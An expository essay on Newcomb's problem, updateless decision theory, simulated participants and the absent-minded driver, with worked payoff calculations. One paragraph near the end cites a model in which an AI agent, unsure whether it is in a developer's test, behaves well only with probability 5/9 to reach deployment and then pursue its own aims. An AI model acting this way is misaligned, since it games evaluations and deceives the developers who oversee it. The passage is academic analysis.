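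The coin-toss model also makes the low threshold easier to understand. An Omega with accuracy *p* could be one that simulates you with probability 2*p* − 1 and otherwise fills the box at random. Two-boxing gains you $1,000 when the box is filled at random and loses you $999,000 when Omega simulates you. At the threshold accuracy of 0.5005, Omega simulates you once in 1,000 runs, and that one loss of $999,000 cancels out the 999 gains of $1,000.

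The calculation works only if *p* is Omega's accuracy *given* what you choose. Neal points out that the philosopher Isaac Levi instead took Omega's reliability to be its overall rate of success. Suppose 99% of participants one-box and Omega puts the million in the box for everybody. Omega is right 99% of the time, but you would get the million whatever you did, so you should take both boxes.

More generally, suppose Omega is right with probability *a* about people who one-box and *b* about people who two-box. One-boxing is worth *aX* and two-boxing is worth $1,000 + (1 − *b*)*X*, so one-boxing is better when *a* + *b* − 1 exceeds $1,000/*X*. For the Omega that fills every box, *a* is 1 and *b* is 0, so the left side is zero. Armstrong's two pieces can't represent this Omega because they give the same accuracy for both choices. To represent it, you would need to add a piece in which the forecast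 ignores your choice.

### What the sum takes for granted

Apart from counting the forecast as a decision at all, the calculation makes four assumptions:

- The two decisions have the same output, or you know the probability that they do. If you and the simulated participant each toss your own coin, the simulation might one-box while you two-box, which pays $1,001,000. You then have to include the mixed cases as well as the two in which everyone agrees.
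- Both decisions are certain to occur. If Omega made a forecast only some of the time, or ran the simulation and then never offered anyone any real boxes, the existence probabilities would no longer both be 1.
- There is a single payoff, and both decision makers want it to be as large as possible. The money goes to the real participant, so the simulated one has to care about what someone else receives.
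- The simulated participant gets no reward of its own that you also care about.

Neal defends the assumption about caring. The simulated participant will probably stop existing soon after deciding, so it will never spend the money. If you wouldn't care about the real participant's money once you learned you were the simulation, you should choose as though you were real, because only then does your choice matter to you. EDT and CDT then disagree as before, with EDT recommending one box and CDT recommending two.

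But Neal thinks such indifference would be bizarre in someone who can't tell which participant they are. He also doubts that the attitude is coherent. A person changes from minute to minute, so anyone who cared only about "me" in that narrow sense would have no reason to care about their future self either.

The equivalence would fail if the simulated participant received a reward. Suppose Omega gives it a simulated holiday if it two-boxes, and you value that holiday at $2,000,000. With a simulating Omega, two-boxing is then worth $2,001,000 and one-boxing only $1,000,000. With an Omega that works from records, nobody exists to enjoy the holiday, so the totals stay at $1,000 and $1,000,000. Simulations and predictions can replace each other in the sum only if the second decision matters solely through its effect on what Omega does with the box.

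### The same calculation in updateless decision theory

*Updateless decision theory* (UDT) is the rule of choosing the policy with the highest expected payoff under the original probabilities, counting every place where something carries out that policy. Wei Dai proposed it in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), a few weeks before Armstrong's posts. He asks readers to imagine being a decision algorithm, S, which takes all its memories and sensory data as input and returns an output. The world is a larger program that calls S, possibly at several points, and every call with the same input gets the same output. The agent should therefore work out how the whole program would run for each possible output, and choose the one with the highest expected utility.

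On this picture, a simulation of you is another call to S. A prediction without simulation can come under the same rule even though the program doesn't call S at that point. Wei Dai distinguishes the *computational* consequences of a choice, which occur where the program calls S itself, from its *logical* consequences, which also occur where it calls a routine whose output is related to S's. If a different routine always returns the same output as S, then choosing an output for S also settles what that routine returns. The relation can be weaker, as when the other routine agrees with S only for some inputs.

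In *What a reduction of “could” could look like* (2010), the programmer Vladimir Slepnev wrote Newcomb's problem as a world program. The program puts $1,000 in one box, then calls the agent to determine whether to put $1,000,000 in the other. It calls the agent again to determine which boxes to take, and returns the total winnings. An agent that can read this program looks for proofs of statements such as "if I return 'one box', the world returns 1,000,000". It can prove that one-boxing leads to 1,000,000 and two-boxing to 1,000 without examining its own code. These are Armstrong's two totals. Nothing in the program marks either call as the real one, so the agent doesn't need to work out which call it is.

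Such a search for proofs has a logical difficulty. The agent will return only one answer, and in ordinary logic, any statement of the form "if I return the other answer, then…" is true, however absurd its ending. Slepnev's later post, *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (2011), avoids this by giving the agent an imaginary device that can tell whether a statement has a proof. The agent's first rule is to take an action if there is a proof that it won't take it. Suppose there were a proof that one-boxing leads to 42. Together with the proof that one-boxing leads to 1,000,000, this would prove that the agent doesn't one-box. The agent would then one-box by the first rule, so the logical system would have proved something false. As long as the system proves only truths, the only provable values are 1,000,000 for one-boxing and 1,000 for two-boxing, and the agent one-boxes.

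Both of Slepnev's programs use the same agent routine for the forecast and for the choice. In a comment on the earlier post, he said that using a different routine for the forecast would make no difference if it *provably* returned the same value, because the agent would notice the match. A commenter on the later post pointed out that none of the proofs work unless the agent can verify that the two routines match.

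Nobody could prove that a forecast based on church membership lists will match the agent's choice, so an agent facing that kind of Omega has to use probabilities. In another of his examples, Wei Dai gives Omega a separate prediction routine, and the agent has to inspect it and estimate its accuracy. If the agent concludes that the routine will match its output with probability *p*, whichever output it returns, UDT values one-boxing at *pX* and two-boxing at $1,000 + (1 − *p*)*X*, as Armstrong does. Wei Dai didn't explain how to form such estimates. He assigned the task to a "mathematical intuition" subroutine and listed uncertainty about mathematics and logic as an open problem.

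AlephNeil restated UDT without computer code in *What is Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory?* (2010). In AlephNeil's diagrams, a game branches where the player chooses, where a chance event occurs, and where a mechanical predictor follows the player's strategy, whether or not the player has carried it out yet. Under UDT, the player picks the strategy with the highest expected payoff over the whole diagram.

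AlephNeil claims that, in decision theory, you can replace a predictor's branching point with a point where the player chooses, unable to tell it apart from their original choice. This is Armstrong's equivalence as a rule for redrawing diagrams. But AlephNeil derives it from strong philosophical views, including that you are no different in principle from a functionally identical automaton and that no subjective identity persists over time. Armstrong's arithmetic doesn't depend on those views, because the totals are the same even if you are certain that you are not the forecast.

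UDT also does without credit shares, because it multiplies the whole payoff in each possible world by that world's probability and adds up the results. Wei Dai told Armstrong that talk of responsibility seemed to add complexity for no benefit, and asked what advantage the method had over UDT. Armstrong replied that if UDT gave the same answers, his approach had no advantage, though some people might find it easier to think about.

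## Would a causal reasoner who might be the simulation take one box?

Armstrong's method and updateless decision theory both compare the outcome if all the correlated decisions go one way with the outcome if they all go the other. A causal reasoner considers only what their own decision will change, so they take both boxes if Omega predicts from records. But if Omega runs a simulation, the possibility of being the simulated participant can lead them to take one box without abandoning causal decision theory.

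### Where the argument came from

Several people thought of this independently. Neal (2006), in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*, recalls writing a paper on the idea about twenty years earlier, which the philosophy journal *Mind* rejected. Aaronson published the idea on his blog in November 2005, and a blogger using the name Count Iblis did the same a month later.

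In 1979, David Lewis called simulation the predictive process "par excellence" and imagined a forecaster who puts a replica of Lewis in a replica of his predicament to see what it does. Neal finds it strange that such simulations came up several times in writing on Newcomb's problem before anyone noticed that the person choosing might not know whether they were one.

Aaronson defines "you" as anything that suffices to predict your future behaviour. He admits the definition is circular. It implies that anything that can predict you as well as you can predict yourself is another copy of you.

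He also argues that Omega would need a copy of you to predict your choice, because you can base that choice on anything you like. He imagines a participant who remembers a summer camp and a hidden candy bar, counts the letters in a few of the remembered words, gets 27, and takes one box because 27 is odd. To foresee this, Omega would have to follow the same chain of memories. Aaronson calls the task "you-complete", meaning that anyone who could predict how many boxes you will take could predict everything else about you. He adapts the term from computer science, where it describes problems whose solution would also solve a whole class of others.

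Readers of the blog questioned this step. Wolfgang thought that Omega might need to model only a small part of your brain, and another reader doubted that people can base a choice on just any aspect of their experience. Aaronson replied that Omega has to predict only what might affect your choice, but that this still creates another instance of you, at least while you are choosing. Wolfgang also pointed out that the argument could undermine itself by becoming famous, because Omega would then only have to check whether you knew and accepted it. If everybody one-boxed for that reason, Omega would fill every box, and you would do better to take both.

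The claim is weaker still if Omega doesn't have to be nearly perfect. In *PHYS771 Lecture 18*, Aaronson agreed with a student who said a limited set of data would probably be enough to predict people very well most of the time. He had once written a simple program that guessed which of two keys a person would press next, and it was right 70% to 80% of the time. An Omega with that accuracy would be enough to make causal and evidential reasoners disagree, but nobody would think such a program had created a second you. Aaronson repeated his argument in a chapter of his 2013 book *Quantum Computing Since Democritus*, which grew out of these lectures.

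In Neal's version, the simulated participant is conscious because of functionalism. Predicting your choice accurately would not be enough to make it conscious, or to make it you. If the simulation had no experiences, you would know from having experiences that you were not the simulation. Neal would then treat its output like a forecast drawn from records, and a causal reasoner would take both boxes.

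His 2006 paper presents the problem as a warning about thought experiments. People grant Omega a fantastic power that requires a simulation, then rely on the ordinary premise that Omega filled the box before they began to think, even though the simulation undermines it.

The argument also bears on one of Nozick's defences of two-boxing, in which a friend can see into the opaque box. Whatever the friend sees, they would want you to take both boxes, so it seems that you should. Neal replied that the friend may not exist if you are the simulation, and that a friend who was present and understood the situation would recommend one box. The second point holds only if the friend is as uncertain as you are, because a friend who knew that both of you were real would still tell you to take the extra $1,000.

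### What each participant's decision changes

Neal's 2026 paper works through the idea as a full calculation. In it, Omega runs one simulation and fills the opaque box if the simulated participant one-boxes. You can't tell which participant you are, and you want the real one to do well whichever you are. Neal sets aside the possibility that there is no real participant and no money, although he thinks this would be a major concern in practice.

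You are either real or simulated, and the other participant takes either one box or two. This gives four possible situations, in which the real participant receives:

| | You are real, the simulation one-boxes | You are real, the simulation two-boxes | You are simulated, the real participant one-boxes | You are simulated, the real participant two-boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| You one-box | $1,000,000 | $0 | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
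| You two-box | $1,001,000 | $1,000 | $0 | $1,000 |
| Gain from one-boxing | −$1,000 | −$1,000 | +$1,000,000 | +$1,000,000 |

Two-boxing is better in the first two columns and one-boxing is better in the last two, so neither choice dominates and a causal reasoner has to consider how likely the columns are. Only the probability that you are real matters, because the gain or loss from taking one box instead of two doesn't depend on what the other participant does. Neal assigns a probability of 1/2 to being real and 1/2 to being simulated. Your decision doesn't change these probabilities, because choosing one box is no more typical of a simulated participant than of a real one. Weighting the $1,000,000 gain and the $1,000 loss equally gives the expected gain of $499,500 mentioned earlier.

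Neal gets the same result by averaging the payoffs for the real and simulated positions before comparing the choices. If the other participant one-boxes, one-boxing pays $1,000,000. Two-boxing pays $1,001,000 if you are the real participant and nothing if you are the simulation, for an average of $500,500. If the other participant two-boxes, one-boxing pays an average of $500,500 and two-boxing pays $1,000. One-boxing is ahead by $499,500 in both cases, so it is the dominant choice once you average over who you might be.

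The conclusion doesn't require that you be equally likely to be real or simulated. If *c* is your probability of being the simulation, the expected gain from one-boxing rather than two-boxing is *c* × $1,000,000 − (1 − *c*) × $1,000, which is positive whenever *c* is above 1/1,001. Someone who is 99% sure that they are real still expects to gain $9,010 by one-boxing. Neal assumes that functionalism is true and that you know Omega uses a simulation, but a causal reasoner with serious doubts about either could still have reason to one-box.

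A commenter on Aaronson's blog joked that he would take one box as the simulation, so that the real him could get both. That would be the best outcome, at $1,001,000, and causal decision theory recommends it to participants who know which one they are. Aaronson replied that the real you will take one box too, because the two of you are effectively the same person. Neal's calculation doesn't depend on that claim, since the plan fails even without it: neither participant knows whether he is the simulation.

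You could object that this is no longer Newcomb's problem, because participants are supposed to know how the game works, including that Omega filled the box before they chose, and someone who might be the simulation doesn't know that. Neal accepts that you could define the problem this way, but he thinks near-perfect prediction requires a simulation, so he concludes that a Newcomb problem with a near-perfect Omega would then be impossible. If participants might be the simulation, both CDT and EDT recommend one box. Either way, he argues, the strong intuition that you should one-box against a near-perfect Omega is no evidence for EDT over CDT.

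### From one decision maker to two

The causal reasoner's $499,500 is the gain per decision maker, and the two participants' gains add up to the ex ante difference of $999,000. If both participants two-box, the real one gets $1,000. If only the simulated participant switches to one-boxing, the payoff rises by $1,000,000 to $1,001,000. If the real participant then switches too, it falls by $1,000 to $1,000,000, for a total gain of $999,000. Switching them in the opposite order takes the payoff from $1,000 to nothing and then to $1,000,000, so each decision has the same effect in either order.

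On this view, your decision affects either the forecast or the physical choice, but never both. Cooper and colleagues contrast it with theories in which you choose the logical fact of what your way of deciding leads to, rather than a physical act. That fact influences both the forecast and the act, so you can credit a single choice with the whole $999,000. These theories recommend one-boxing without appealing to the possibility that you are simulated, but they rely on a sense of "influence" that many causal theorists would reject, whereas Neal's argument relies only on ordinary causation and uncertainty about who you are.

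### More than one simulation

The difference between the effect of one decision and the total effect of all the decisions is clearer if Omega runs more simulations. Suppose it runs *k* identical simulations, picks one at random and bases its prediction on that simulation's decision. Since there are always *k* + 1 decision makers, halfers and thirders agree that you have a 1/(*k* + 1) chance of being the real one.

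If you are real, one-boxing still costs $1,000. If you are one of the simulated participants, there is only a 1/*k* chance that Omega follows your decision, so one-boxing is worth $1,000,000/*k*. The expected gain is:

*k*/(*k* + 1) × $1,000,000/*k* − 1/(*k* + 1) × $1,000 = $999,000/(*k* + 1)

| Number of simulations | Probability that you are real | Expected effect of one simulated decision | Expected gain from one-boxing, per decision maker |
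|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | $1,000,000 | $499,500 |
| 3 | 1/4 | $333,333 | $249,750 |
| 9 | 1/10 | $111,111 | $99,900 |
| 999 | 1/1,000 | $1,001 | $999 |

The gain per decision maker can be as small as you like, but it is never negative, and multiplying it by the number of decision makers always gives $999,000. Adding simulations makes it more likely that you are simulated but less likely that your decision is the one that counts, and these two changes cancel.

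As in the green rooms, making only one of these adjustments leads to errors. With nine simulations, someone who counts the full million for each of them calculates a gain of 9/10 × $1,000,000 − 1/10 × $1,000 = $899,900. Across ten decision makers, this adds up to almost $9,000,000, although only $1,000,000 can be won.

The opposite mistake is to divide the million among the simulations while still giving yourself a 1/2 chance of being real, perhaps because "real" and "simulated" sound equally likely. This gives the right choice when Omega runs fewer than 1,000 simulations. With more than 1,000, each simulated decision affects the payoff by less than $1,000, so people who reason this way take both boxes and end up with $1,000 instead of $1,000,000.

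The total here is the same even if identical simulations shouldn't be counted separately. Neal raises a similar question about an artificial intelligence that takes part in the problem: are there two conscious beings or only one when two computers run the same program in identical surroundings, and does the answer matter for anything? If all *k* simulations amount to one mind making one decision, you are that mind with probability 1/2 and its decision is worth the full $1,000,000. The gain per decision maker is then $499,500 again, and with two decision makers the total is still $999,000.

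Cooper and colleagues prove a more general result about causal reasoners who are thirders. If you can model a forecast with some number of simulations, you can also model it with one more, for example by having the predictor ignore the extra one. A thirder who uses causal decision theory will accept the same policies whichever number they assume. The set of acceptable policies always includes the best one ex ante. (An Omega that follows the majority of its simulations needs a different calculation, because one vote then matters only if the others are evenly split.)

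### When the simulation makes mistakes

So far we have assumed that the simulated participant decides as you do and that Omega acts on that decision. If Omega is right only 80% of the time, the simulation might sometimes decide differently from you, or Omega might sometimes fail to act on the simulation's decision. Omega's accuracy might be the same in both cases, but the causal effects of your choice are different.

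Suppose first that the simulation is faithful, but the careless assistant who fills the box does the opposite of what it indicates 20% of the time. If you are the simulated participant, one-boxing raises the probability that the million goes into the box from 20% to 80%, which is worth $600,000. If you are real, one-boxing costs $1,000. The net gain is $599,000, or $299,500 per decision maker.

Armstrong's mixture of matching and opposite forecasts gives the same total. If *R* is Omega's accuracy, both calculations put the advantage of one-boxing at (2*R* − 1) × $1,000,000 − $1,000. The causal reasoner therefore one-boxes only if *R* is above 0.5005, which is also the evidential reasoner's threshold.

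Now suppose the assistant makes no errors, but the simulated participant decides differently from the real one 20% of the time. If you are the simulated participant, your decision still determines what goes into the box, so one-boxing is worth $1,000,000. If you are real, one-boxing still costs $1,000. The causal effects then add up to $999,000, however accurate the simulation is.

This total is too high for someone choosing a policy for the real participant. People who one-box find the million 80% of the time and average $800,000, while people who two-box find it 20% of the time and average $201,000. The difference is $599,000, as in the mixture. The causal total is $400,000 higher because it adds the effects of two decisions as if they always changed together. In Armstrong's mixture, 20% of the time the simulation does the opposite of what you do. If you change to one-boxing in those cases,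 the simulation changes to two-boxing, which takes the million out of the box.

Neal's evidential calculation gives a third figure. It doesn't assume that you are real, so it averages over both positions. At 80% accuracy:

- If you are real, one-boxing is worth $800,000 and two-boxing $201,000, a difference of $599,000.
- If you are simulated and one-box, the million is certain to be in the box, and there is a 20% chance that the real participant takes the extra $1,000 as well. This is worth $1,000,200. If you two-box, the real participant has an 80% chance of getting $1,000 and otherwise gets nothing, which is worth $800. The difference is $999,400.

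The average of the two differences is $799,200. In general, Neal's evidential advantage is $999,000 × *R*, where *R* is the chance that the participants agree and $999,000 is the difference in payoff between both one-boxing and both two-boxing. The cases in which they disagree cancel out in his comparison, because they pay an average of $500,500 whichever choice you make.

The calculation assumes that the probability of the two participants' decisions matching is the same given the real one's decision as given the simulated one's. If we read these probabilities as population frequencies, the assumption holds exactly for an imperfect simulation only if one-boxers and two-boxers are equally common.

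For an Omega that is right 80% of the time, the advantages of one-boxing are:

| | The assistant makes the errors | The simulation decides differently |
|---|---|---|
| Causal effects, added over both participants | $599,000 | $999,000 |
| Evidential calculation, not knowing which participant you are | $599,000 | $799,200 |
| Armstrong's mixture | $599,000 | $599,000 |

Neal says the first two figures in the right-hand column differ because the two theories measure different things. The causal effect of your decision doesn't depend on whether the other participant agrees with you. An evidential reasoner also counts the good news that the other participant will probably one-box too, and this news is worth less if the simulation is less reliable.

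All the figures in the table favour one-boxing, but the calculations behind them can lead to different choices at lower accuracies. If the simulation agreed with you only half the time, the causal total would still be $999,000 and Neal's evidential figure would be $499,500. In the mixture, two-boxing would be better by $1,000, because the real participant's choice would provide no evidence about what was in the box.

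Neal applies his formula only to almost perfect simulations. At 99.99% accuracy, the three figures are $999,000, about $998,900 and $998,800, so the differences are too small to matter. He finds it hard to imagine a simulation good enough to leave you unsure whether you are in it that still matches the real participant only 70% of the time. He thinks a moderately accurate Omega with a simulation is easier to imagine if an assistant makes most of the errors.

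Neal's 2006 paper gives another reason to distinguish the assistant's random mistakes from errors in the simulation. The assistant's mistakes affect every type of participant equally, so you have no reason to think that you in particular can beat Omega. A faulty simulation may go wrong for particular people, such as those who happen to think of a certain argument. If you have just thought of that argument, Omega's overall record may not apply to you. Neal concludes that simulation errors of this kind undermine the Newcomb problem itself, but that the assistant's errors do not, even if they are quite frequent.

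If the simulation's mistakes are random, however, you can model them in a way that restores the match with the mixture. Cooper and colleagues do something similar for a person whose medication has a 20% chance of confusing her, so that she chooses at random. They treat the medicated person as simulating her clear-headed self 80% of the time and choosing randomly otherwise. Similarly, you could treat an 80% accurate simulation as one that reproduces your decision 60% of the time and otherwise picks at random, since half of the random picks will match. One-boxing then gains 60% of $1,000,000 through the simulation and costs the real participant $1,000, for a net gain of $599,000. But on this model, there is only a 60% chance that a second version of you makes a decision.

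## Why does the probability that each copy exists matter?

In most of the problems so far, you could leave out the existence probabilities, or divide the total by the number of decision makers, and still make the right choice. Both shortcuts can fail when a decision maker may never exist, and they cause the worst errors when your choice affects whether it will. The standard example is the absent-minded driver, which Piccione and Rubinstein's *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (1997) presented as a paradox about planning.

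### The absent-minded driver

A driver plans his trip home before setting out. The highway has two exits. The first leads to a disastrous area (payoff 0) and the second leads home (payoff 4). If he takes neither, he spends the night in a motel (payoff 1). The two junctions look the same, and when he reaches one he can't remember whether he has already passed another, so his plan must be the same for both.

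If the driver can't randomize, exiting gives him 0 and continuing gives him 1, so he plans to continue. But when he reaches a junction, he thinks he is equally likely to be at either one, since he expects to drive past both. Exiting now therefore seems to be worth 1/2 × 0 + 1/2 × 4 = 2. He wants to abandon his plan, although his preferences haven't changed and he knew in the bar that he would reach a junction.

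He can do better by randomising. Let *p* be the probability that he continues at any junction he reaches. He gets home with probability *p*(1 − *p*) and ends up at the motel with probability *p*², so the trip is worth

4*p*(1 − *p*) + *p*² = 4*p* − 3*p*².

Tossing a fair coin gives 1.25. The best policy is to continue two-thirds of the time, which gives 4/3, or about 1.33.

Armstrong's three steps give the same formula. There are two possible decision makers, the driver at the first junction and the driver at the second. It takes two decisions to reach either home or the motel, so each driver gets half the credit for those payoffs:

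- The driver at the first junction certainly exists. His expected share is [4*p*(1 − *p*) + *p*²]/2.
- The driver at the second junction exists with probability *p*. Once he is there, his expected share is [4(1 − *p*) + *p*]/2.

Multiplying the second share by *p* makes it equal to the first, and they add up to 4*p*(1 − *p*) + *p*². When *p* is 2/3, each driver contributes 2/3.

If you leave out the existence probability and add the two shares, the total is highest when *p* is 1/6. This counts the rewards of the driver at the second junction in full, even though a driver who continues one time in six rarely gets there. He usually ends up in the disastrous area, and his trip is worth about 0.58.

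### Adding up or averaging

The weights in this calculation are 1 and *p*, which don't add up to 1. It may seem natural to divide by their sum, 1 + *p*, and get an average per decision maker. In Newcomb's problem with one certain simulation, this halves both totals and leaves the choice alone. Here it changes the choice, because *p* is in the divisor. Compare the best policy with a fair coin over 900 trips:

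| | Continue with probability 2/3 | Continue with probability 1/2 |
|---|---|---|
| Trips that end in the disastrous area | 300 | 450 |
| Trips that end at home | 200 | 225 |
| Trips that end at the motel | 400 | 225 |
| Total payoff | 1,200 | 1,125 |
| Payoff per trip | 1.33 | 1.25 |
| Junctions reached | 1,500 | 1,350 |
| Payoff per junction reached | 0.80 | 0.83 |

The fair coin has the higher average payoff per decision only because more trips end after a single decision when the driver uses it. The driver wants to maximize the value of the whole trip, not the average per decision. That average is highest when *p* is about 0.53, where the trip is worth about 1.28.

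In *The Absentminded Driver*, Schwarz (2008) gets the same 0.53 for an evidential reasoner who uses thirding. At a junction, thirding assigns probability 1/(1 + *p*) to being at the first and *p*/(1 + *p*) to being at the second. The evidential reasoner assumes that he would use the same *p* at both, and counts the whole payoff of the trip wherever he is. He therefore values the policy at 2(4*p* − 3*p*²)/(1 + *p*), which is twice the average share. At the maximum, he expects about 1.67, but trips under that policy average only 1.28.

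Dividing was harmless in the green rooms because the average number of deciders didn't depend on what they decided. Armstrong's first version of the method could therefore compare values per individual there, but had to multiply by 1 + *p* to get the value of the driver's trip. This multiplication is unnecessary once each decision maker has an explicit existence probability.

### The view from the junction

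A causal reasoner can also use thirding without being misled. Suppose the driver expects to continue with probability 2/3 at any junction. Of the 1,500 junctions in the table, 900 are first junctions and 600 are second junctions, so he assigns probability 3/5 to being at the first and 2/5 to being at the second. He now considers changing what he does at this junction only, assuming that he will follow his policy if he reaches another.

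- If he exits, he expects 3/5 × 0 + 2/5 × 4 = 8/5.
- If he continues from the first junction, he will exit at the next with probability 1/3, so the rest of the trip is worth 1/3 × 4 + 2/3 × 1 = 2. If he continues from the second, he gets 1. He therefore expects 3/5 × 2 + 2/5 × 1 = 8/5.

The two acts are equally good, so a causal reasoner who expects to follow this policy has no reason to deviate from it. Decision theorists call such a policy *ratifiable*.

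The result of 8/5 is higher than the trip's true value of 4/3 because of the same double counting as in the green rooms. Every trip with a nonzero payoff passes two junctions, so counting the full payoff at each junction doubles the total from 1,200 to 2,400, and dividing by 1,500 gives 8/5. The double counting doesn't matter here because the two acts remain equal in expected utility.

Piccione and Rubinstein proved that this result holds generally for decision problems in which the person may forget earlier choices. In Cooper and colleagues' restatement of the theorem, every ex ante optimal policy is compatible with causal decision theory combined with thirding.

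The driver shows why. Let *c* be the probability with which he expects to continue. At the first junction, continuing instead of exiting gains him 4(1 − *c*) + *c* − 0, or 4 − 3*c*. At the second, it changes his payoff from 4 to 1, a loss of 3. Weighting these effects by the existence probabilities, 1 and *c*, gives

(4 − 3*c*) − 3*c* = 4 − 6*c*.

This is also the slope of 4*c* − 3*c*², the rate at which the trip's value rises as he becomes more likely to continue. The slope is zero at the best policy, *c* = 2/3, so changing a single decision there gains him nothing. He would rather continue if *c* is below 2/3 and exit if it is above.

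Thirding divides the weighted effects by 1 + *c*. For the causal reasoner, this can't turn a gain into a loss, because she compares two acts while expecting the same policy, so both acts have the same divisor. The evidential reasoner compares different policies, each with its own divisor. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) omits the divisor. It values an act by multiplying the probability of reaching each decision point by the expected payoff of taking the act there, then adding the results.

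The argument depends on holding the driver's other decision fixed. Piccione and Rubinstein first considered a driver who keeps his probabilities of 3/5 and 2/5 but imagines choosing a new policy for both this junction and any later one. He would want to continue with probability only 1/3. A driver who reasons this way would be content with just one policy, continuing with probability 4/9, which has an expected payoff of only 1.19.

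In *The Absent-Minded Driver*, Aumann, Hart and Perry replied that there is no paradox, because a planner and a driver at a junction have different things to consider but reach conclusions that don't conflict. Piccione and Rubinstein were less sure. They thought that someone who can commit to a plan should obviously commit to the best one, but they found both ways of reasoning at the junction somewhat appealing and thought neither was universally valid.

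The calculations so far recommend very different policies:

| How the driver calculates | Probability of continuing | Value of the trip |
|---|---|---|
| Adds the shares, weighted by existence probability | 0.67 | 1.33 |
| Adds the shares without weights | 0.17 | 0.58 |
| Averages the weighted shares over the expected number of drivers | 0.53 | 1.28 |
| Uses thirding and holds his other decision fixed | 0.67 | 1.33 |
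| Uses thirding, holds his probabilities fixed and changes his policy from here on | 0.44 | 1.19 |

### What the theorem leaves open

By the theorem, the best policy is always ratifiable, but a ratifiable policy may be a bad one. Suppose you pass two identical junctions and get $10 for turning right at both, $5 for turning left at both, and nothing otherwise. If you expect to turn left, turning right once would cost you $5, so turning left at both is ratifiable even though it pays less. Tewolde and colleagues constructed an extreme case in which all the search algorithms they tried settled on a ratifiable policy, and the gap between its payoff and the best policy's could be as large as you like.

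The driver also has to be able to randomise, because otherwise he has no ratifiable policy. When he expects to continue, exiting seems to be worth 2 and continuing 1. When he expects to exit, he is sure he is at the first junction, and he would rather continue now and exit at the next, for a payoff of 4.

Schwarz adds that even with the right coin in his pocket, a driver who expects to use it is indifferent between exiting and continuing. If every option is equally good, it is unclear why he should be certain that he will use that coin at other junctions. It is also unclear how he should choose if he has only a few coins, all with the wrong biases. A causal driver who expects to continue with probability 2/3 values every coin at 8/5, so he can't tell which is second best. The existence-weighted sum does rank the coins. It values a fair coin at 1.25, which is 1/12 less than the best coin,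 so the driver can work out how much he would pay to swap.

Another of Schwarz's objections fails. Aumann and colleagues' solution has two conditions: the driver does what he expects himself to do, and he can't gain by changing one decision. Schwarz writes that no policy meets both if there is also a motel at the first exit, so that the payoffs are 1, 4 and 1. But with those payoffs the trip is worth 1 + 3*p* − 3*p*², which is highest when *p* is 1/2. A thirder with that policy puts the probability that he is at the first junction at 2/3. Exiting is worth 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 4 = 2, and continuing is worth 2/3 × 2.5 + 1/3 × 1 = 2, so the policy meets both conditions, as the theorem requires.

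A simulation can put an agent in the driver's position. Tewolde and colleagues describe a developer who tests an AI agent in simulation and deploys it only if it behaves well there. In one example, the agent gets 10 for doing what it wants once deployed and 1 for doing what the developer wants, but nothing if it misbehaves in a test. Their developer may run up to two simulations, but if there is always exactly one and the agent behaves well with probability *p*, its expected payoff is *p* × [10(1 − *p*) + *p*]. This is the driver's formula with 10 in place of 4, so the agent does best by behaving well with probability 5/9. The real agent exists as a decision maker only if the simulated one behaved well, whereas the real participant in Newcomb's problem gets to choose regardless of what the simulated one did.

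### A clue about which junction you are at

A commenter asked Armstrong what would happen if the driver had some evidence about where he was. In reply, *Correlated decision making* gives an example with a traffic light at each junction. The first light is green half the time and the second is green two-thirds of the time, so a green light is weak evidence that the driver is at the second junction. The driver continues with probability *r* on red and *g* on green.

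At the first junction, he is equally likely to see either colour, so he continues with probability (*r* + *g*)/2. This is the existence probability of the driver at the second junction. Let *D* be the expected payoff once he is there. With the usual payoffs of 0, 4 and 1,

*D* = 1/3 × (4 − 3*r*) + 2/3 × (4 − 3*g*) = 4 − *r* − 2*g*.

Two decisions produce this payoff, so the driver at the second junction has a credit share of *D*/2. He contributes (*r* + *g*)/2 × *D*/2, or (*r* + *g*)*D*/4, to the total. The driver at the first junction contributes the same amount, so the trip is worth (*r* + *g*)*D*/2.

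Armstrong's total is correct, but he splits the contribution of the driver at the second junction into the wrong factors. He gives this driver an existence probability of *r* + *g*, which can't be a probability because it can be as high as 2, and a share of *D*/4. The probability should be half as large and the share twice as large, so the errors cancel when the two are multiplied.

The error matters if you use the existence probability for anything else. The driver's best policy is to always continue on red and to continue a quarter of the time on green. The trip is then worth 1.5625, so the lights help. The driver at the second junction exists with probability 0.625, but Armstrong's figure would be 1.25, which is impossible for a probability.

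Now suppose the driver sees a green light and uses thirding. The expected number of green lights he meets at the first junction is 1/2, and at the second it is 0.625 × 2/3, or about 0.417. He therefore gives the first junction a probability of 6/11 and the second 5/11. Since *D* is 2.5 under this policy, the two acts come out equal:

- exiting: 5/11 × 4 = 20/11
- continuing: 6/11 × 2.5 + 5/11 × 1 = 20/11

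He has no reason to change his policy on green. For a red light, the same calculation gives 35/17 for continuing and 20/17 for exiting, so continuing is better. If he used 1.25 as the existence probability, he would think he was at the second junction with probability 5/8 when the light was green. Exiting would then seem worth 2.5 and continuing 1.56, so he would exit whenever the light was green and lower the value of his trip to 1.5.

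### An Omega that only sometimes simulates you

The driver's choice affects how many decision makers there are. In Cooper and colleagues' coin-toss version of Newcomb's problem, Omega is right 75% of the time and simulates you only on tails, so the number depends only on the coin. When the prize is $1,000,000, almost any calculation favours one-boxing. To see where the calculations differ, suppose the prize is only $2,500 and the transparent box still holds $1,000.

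Before the problem starts, the policies are worth:

- one-boxing: 0.75 × $2,500 = $1,875
- two-boxing: 0.25 × $2,500 + $1,000 = $1,625

One-boxing is therefore better by $250. You can get the same figure by adding up the causal effects of each copy's decision, weighted by the probability that the copy exists. The real participant certainly exists and loses $1,000 by one-boxing. The simulated participant exists with probability 1/2, and its one-boxing puts $2,500 in the box. The total is 1/2 × $2,500 − $1,000 = $250.

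If you treated the simulated participant as certain to exist, you would calculate $1,500 instead. You would still choose correctly here, but with a prize of $1,500 you would choose wrongly, because one-boxing would seem to gain $500 when it would actually lose $250.

These weights are the same for halfers and thirders. But a causal reasoner who is already facing the boxes has to use one method or the other, and the choice affects the result:

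| | Thirding | Halfing |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that you are real and the coin landed heads | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Probability that you are real and the coin landed tails | 1/3 | 1/4 |
| Probability that you are the simulation | 1/3 | 1/4 |
| Expected gain from one-boxing | 1/3 × $2,500 − 2/3 × $1,000 = $166.67 | 1/4 × $2,500 − 3/4 × $1,000 = −$125 |

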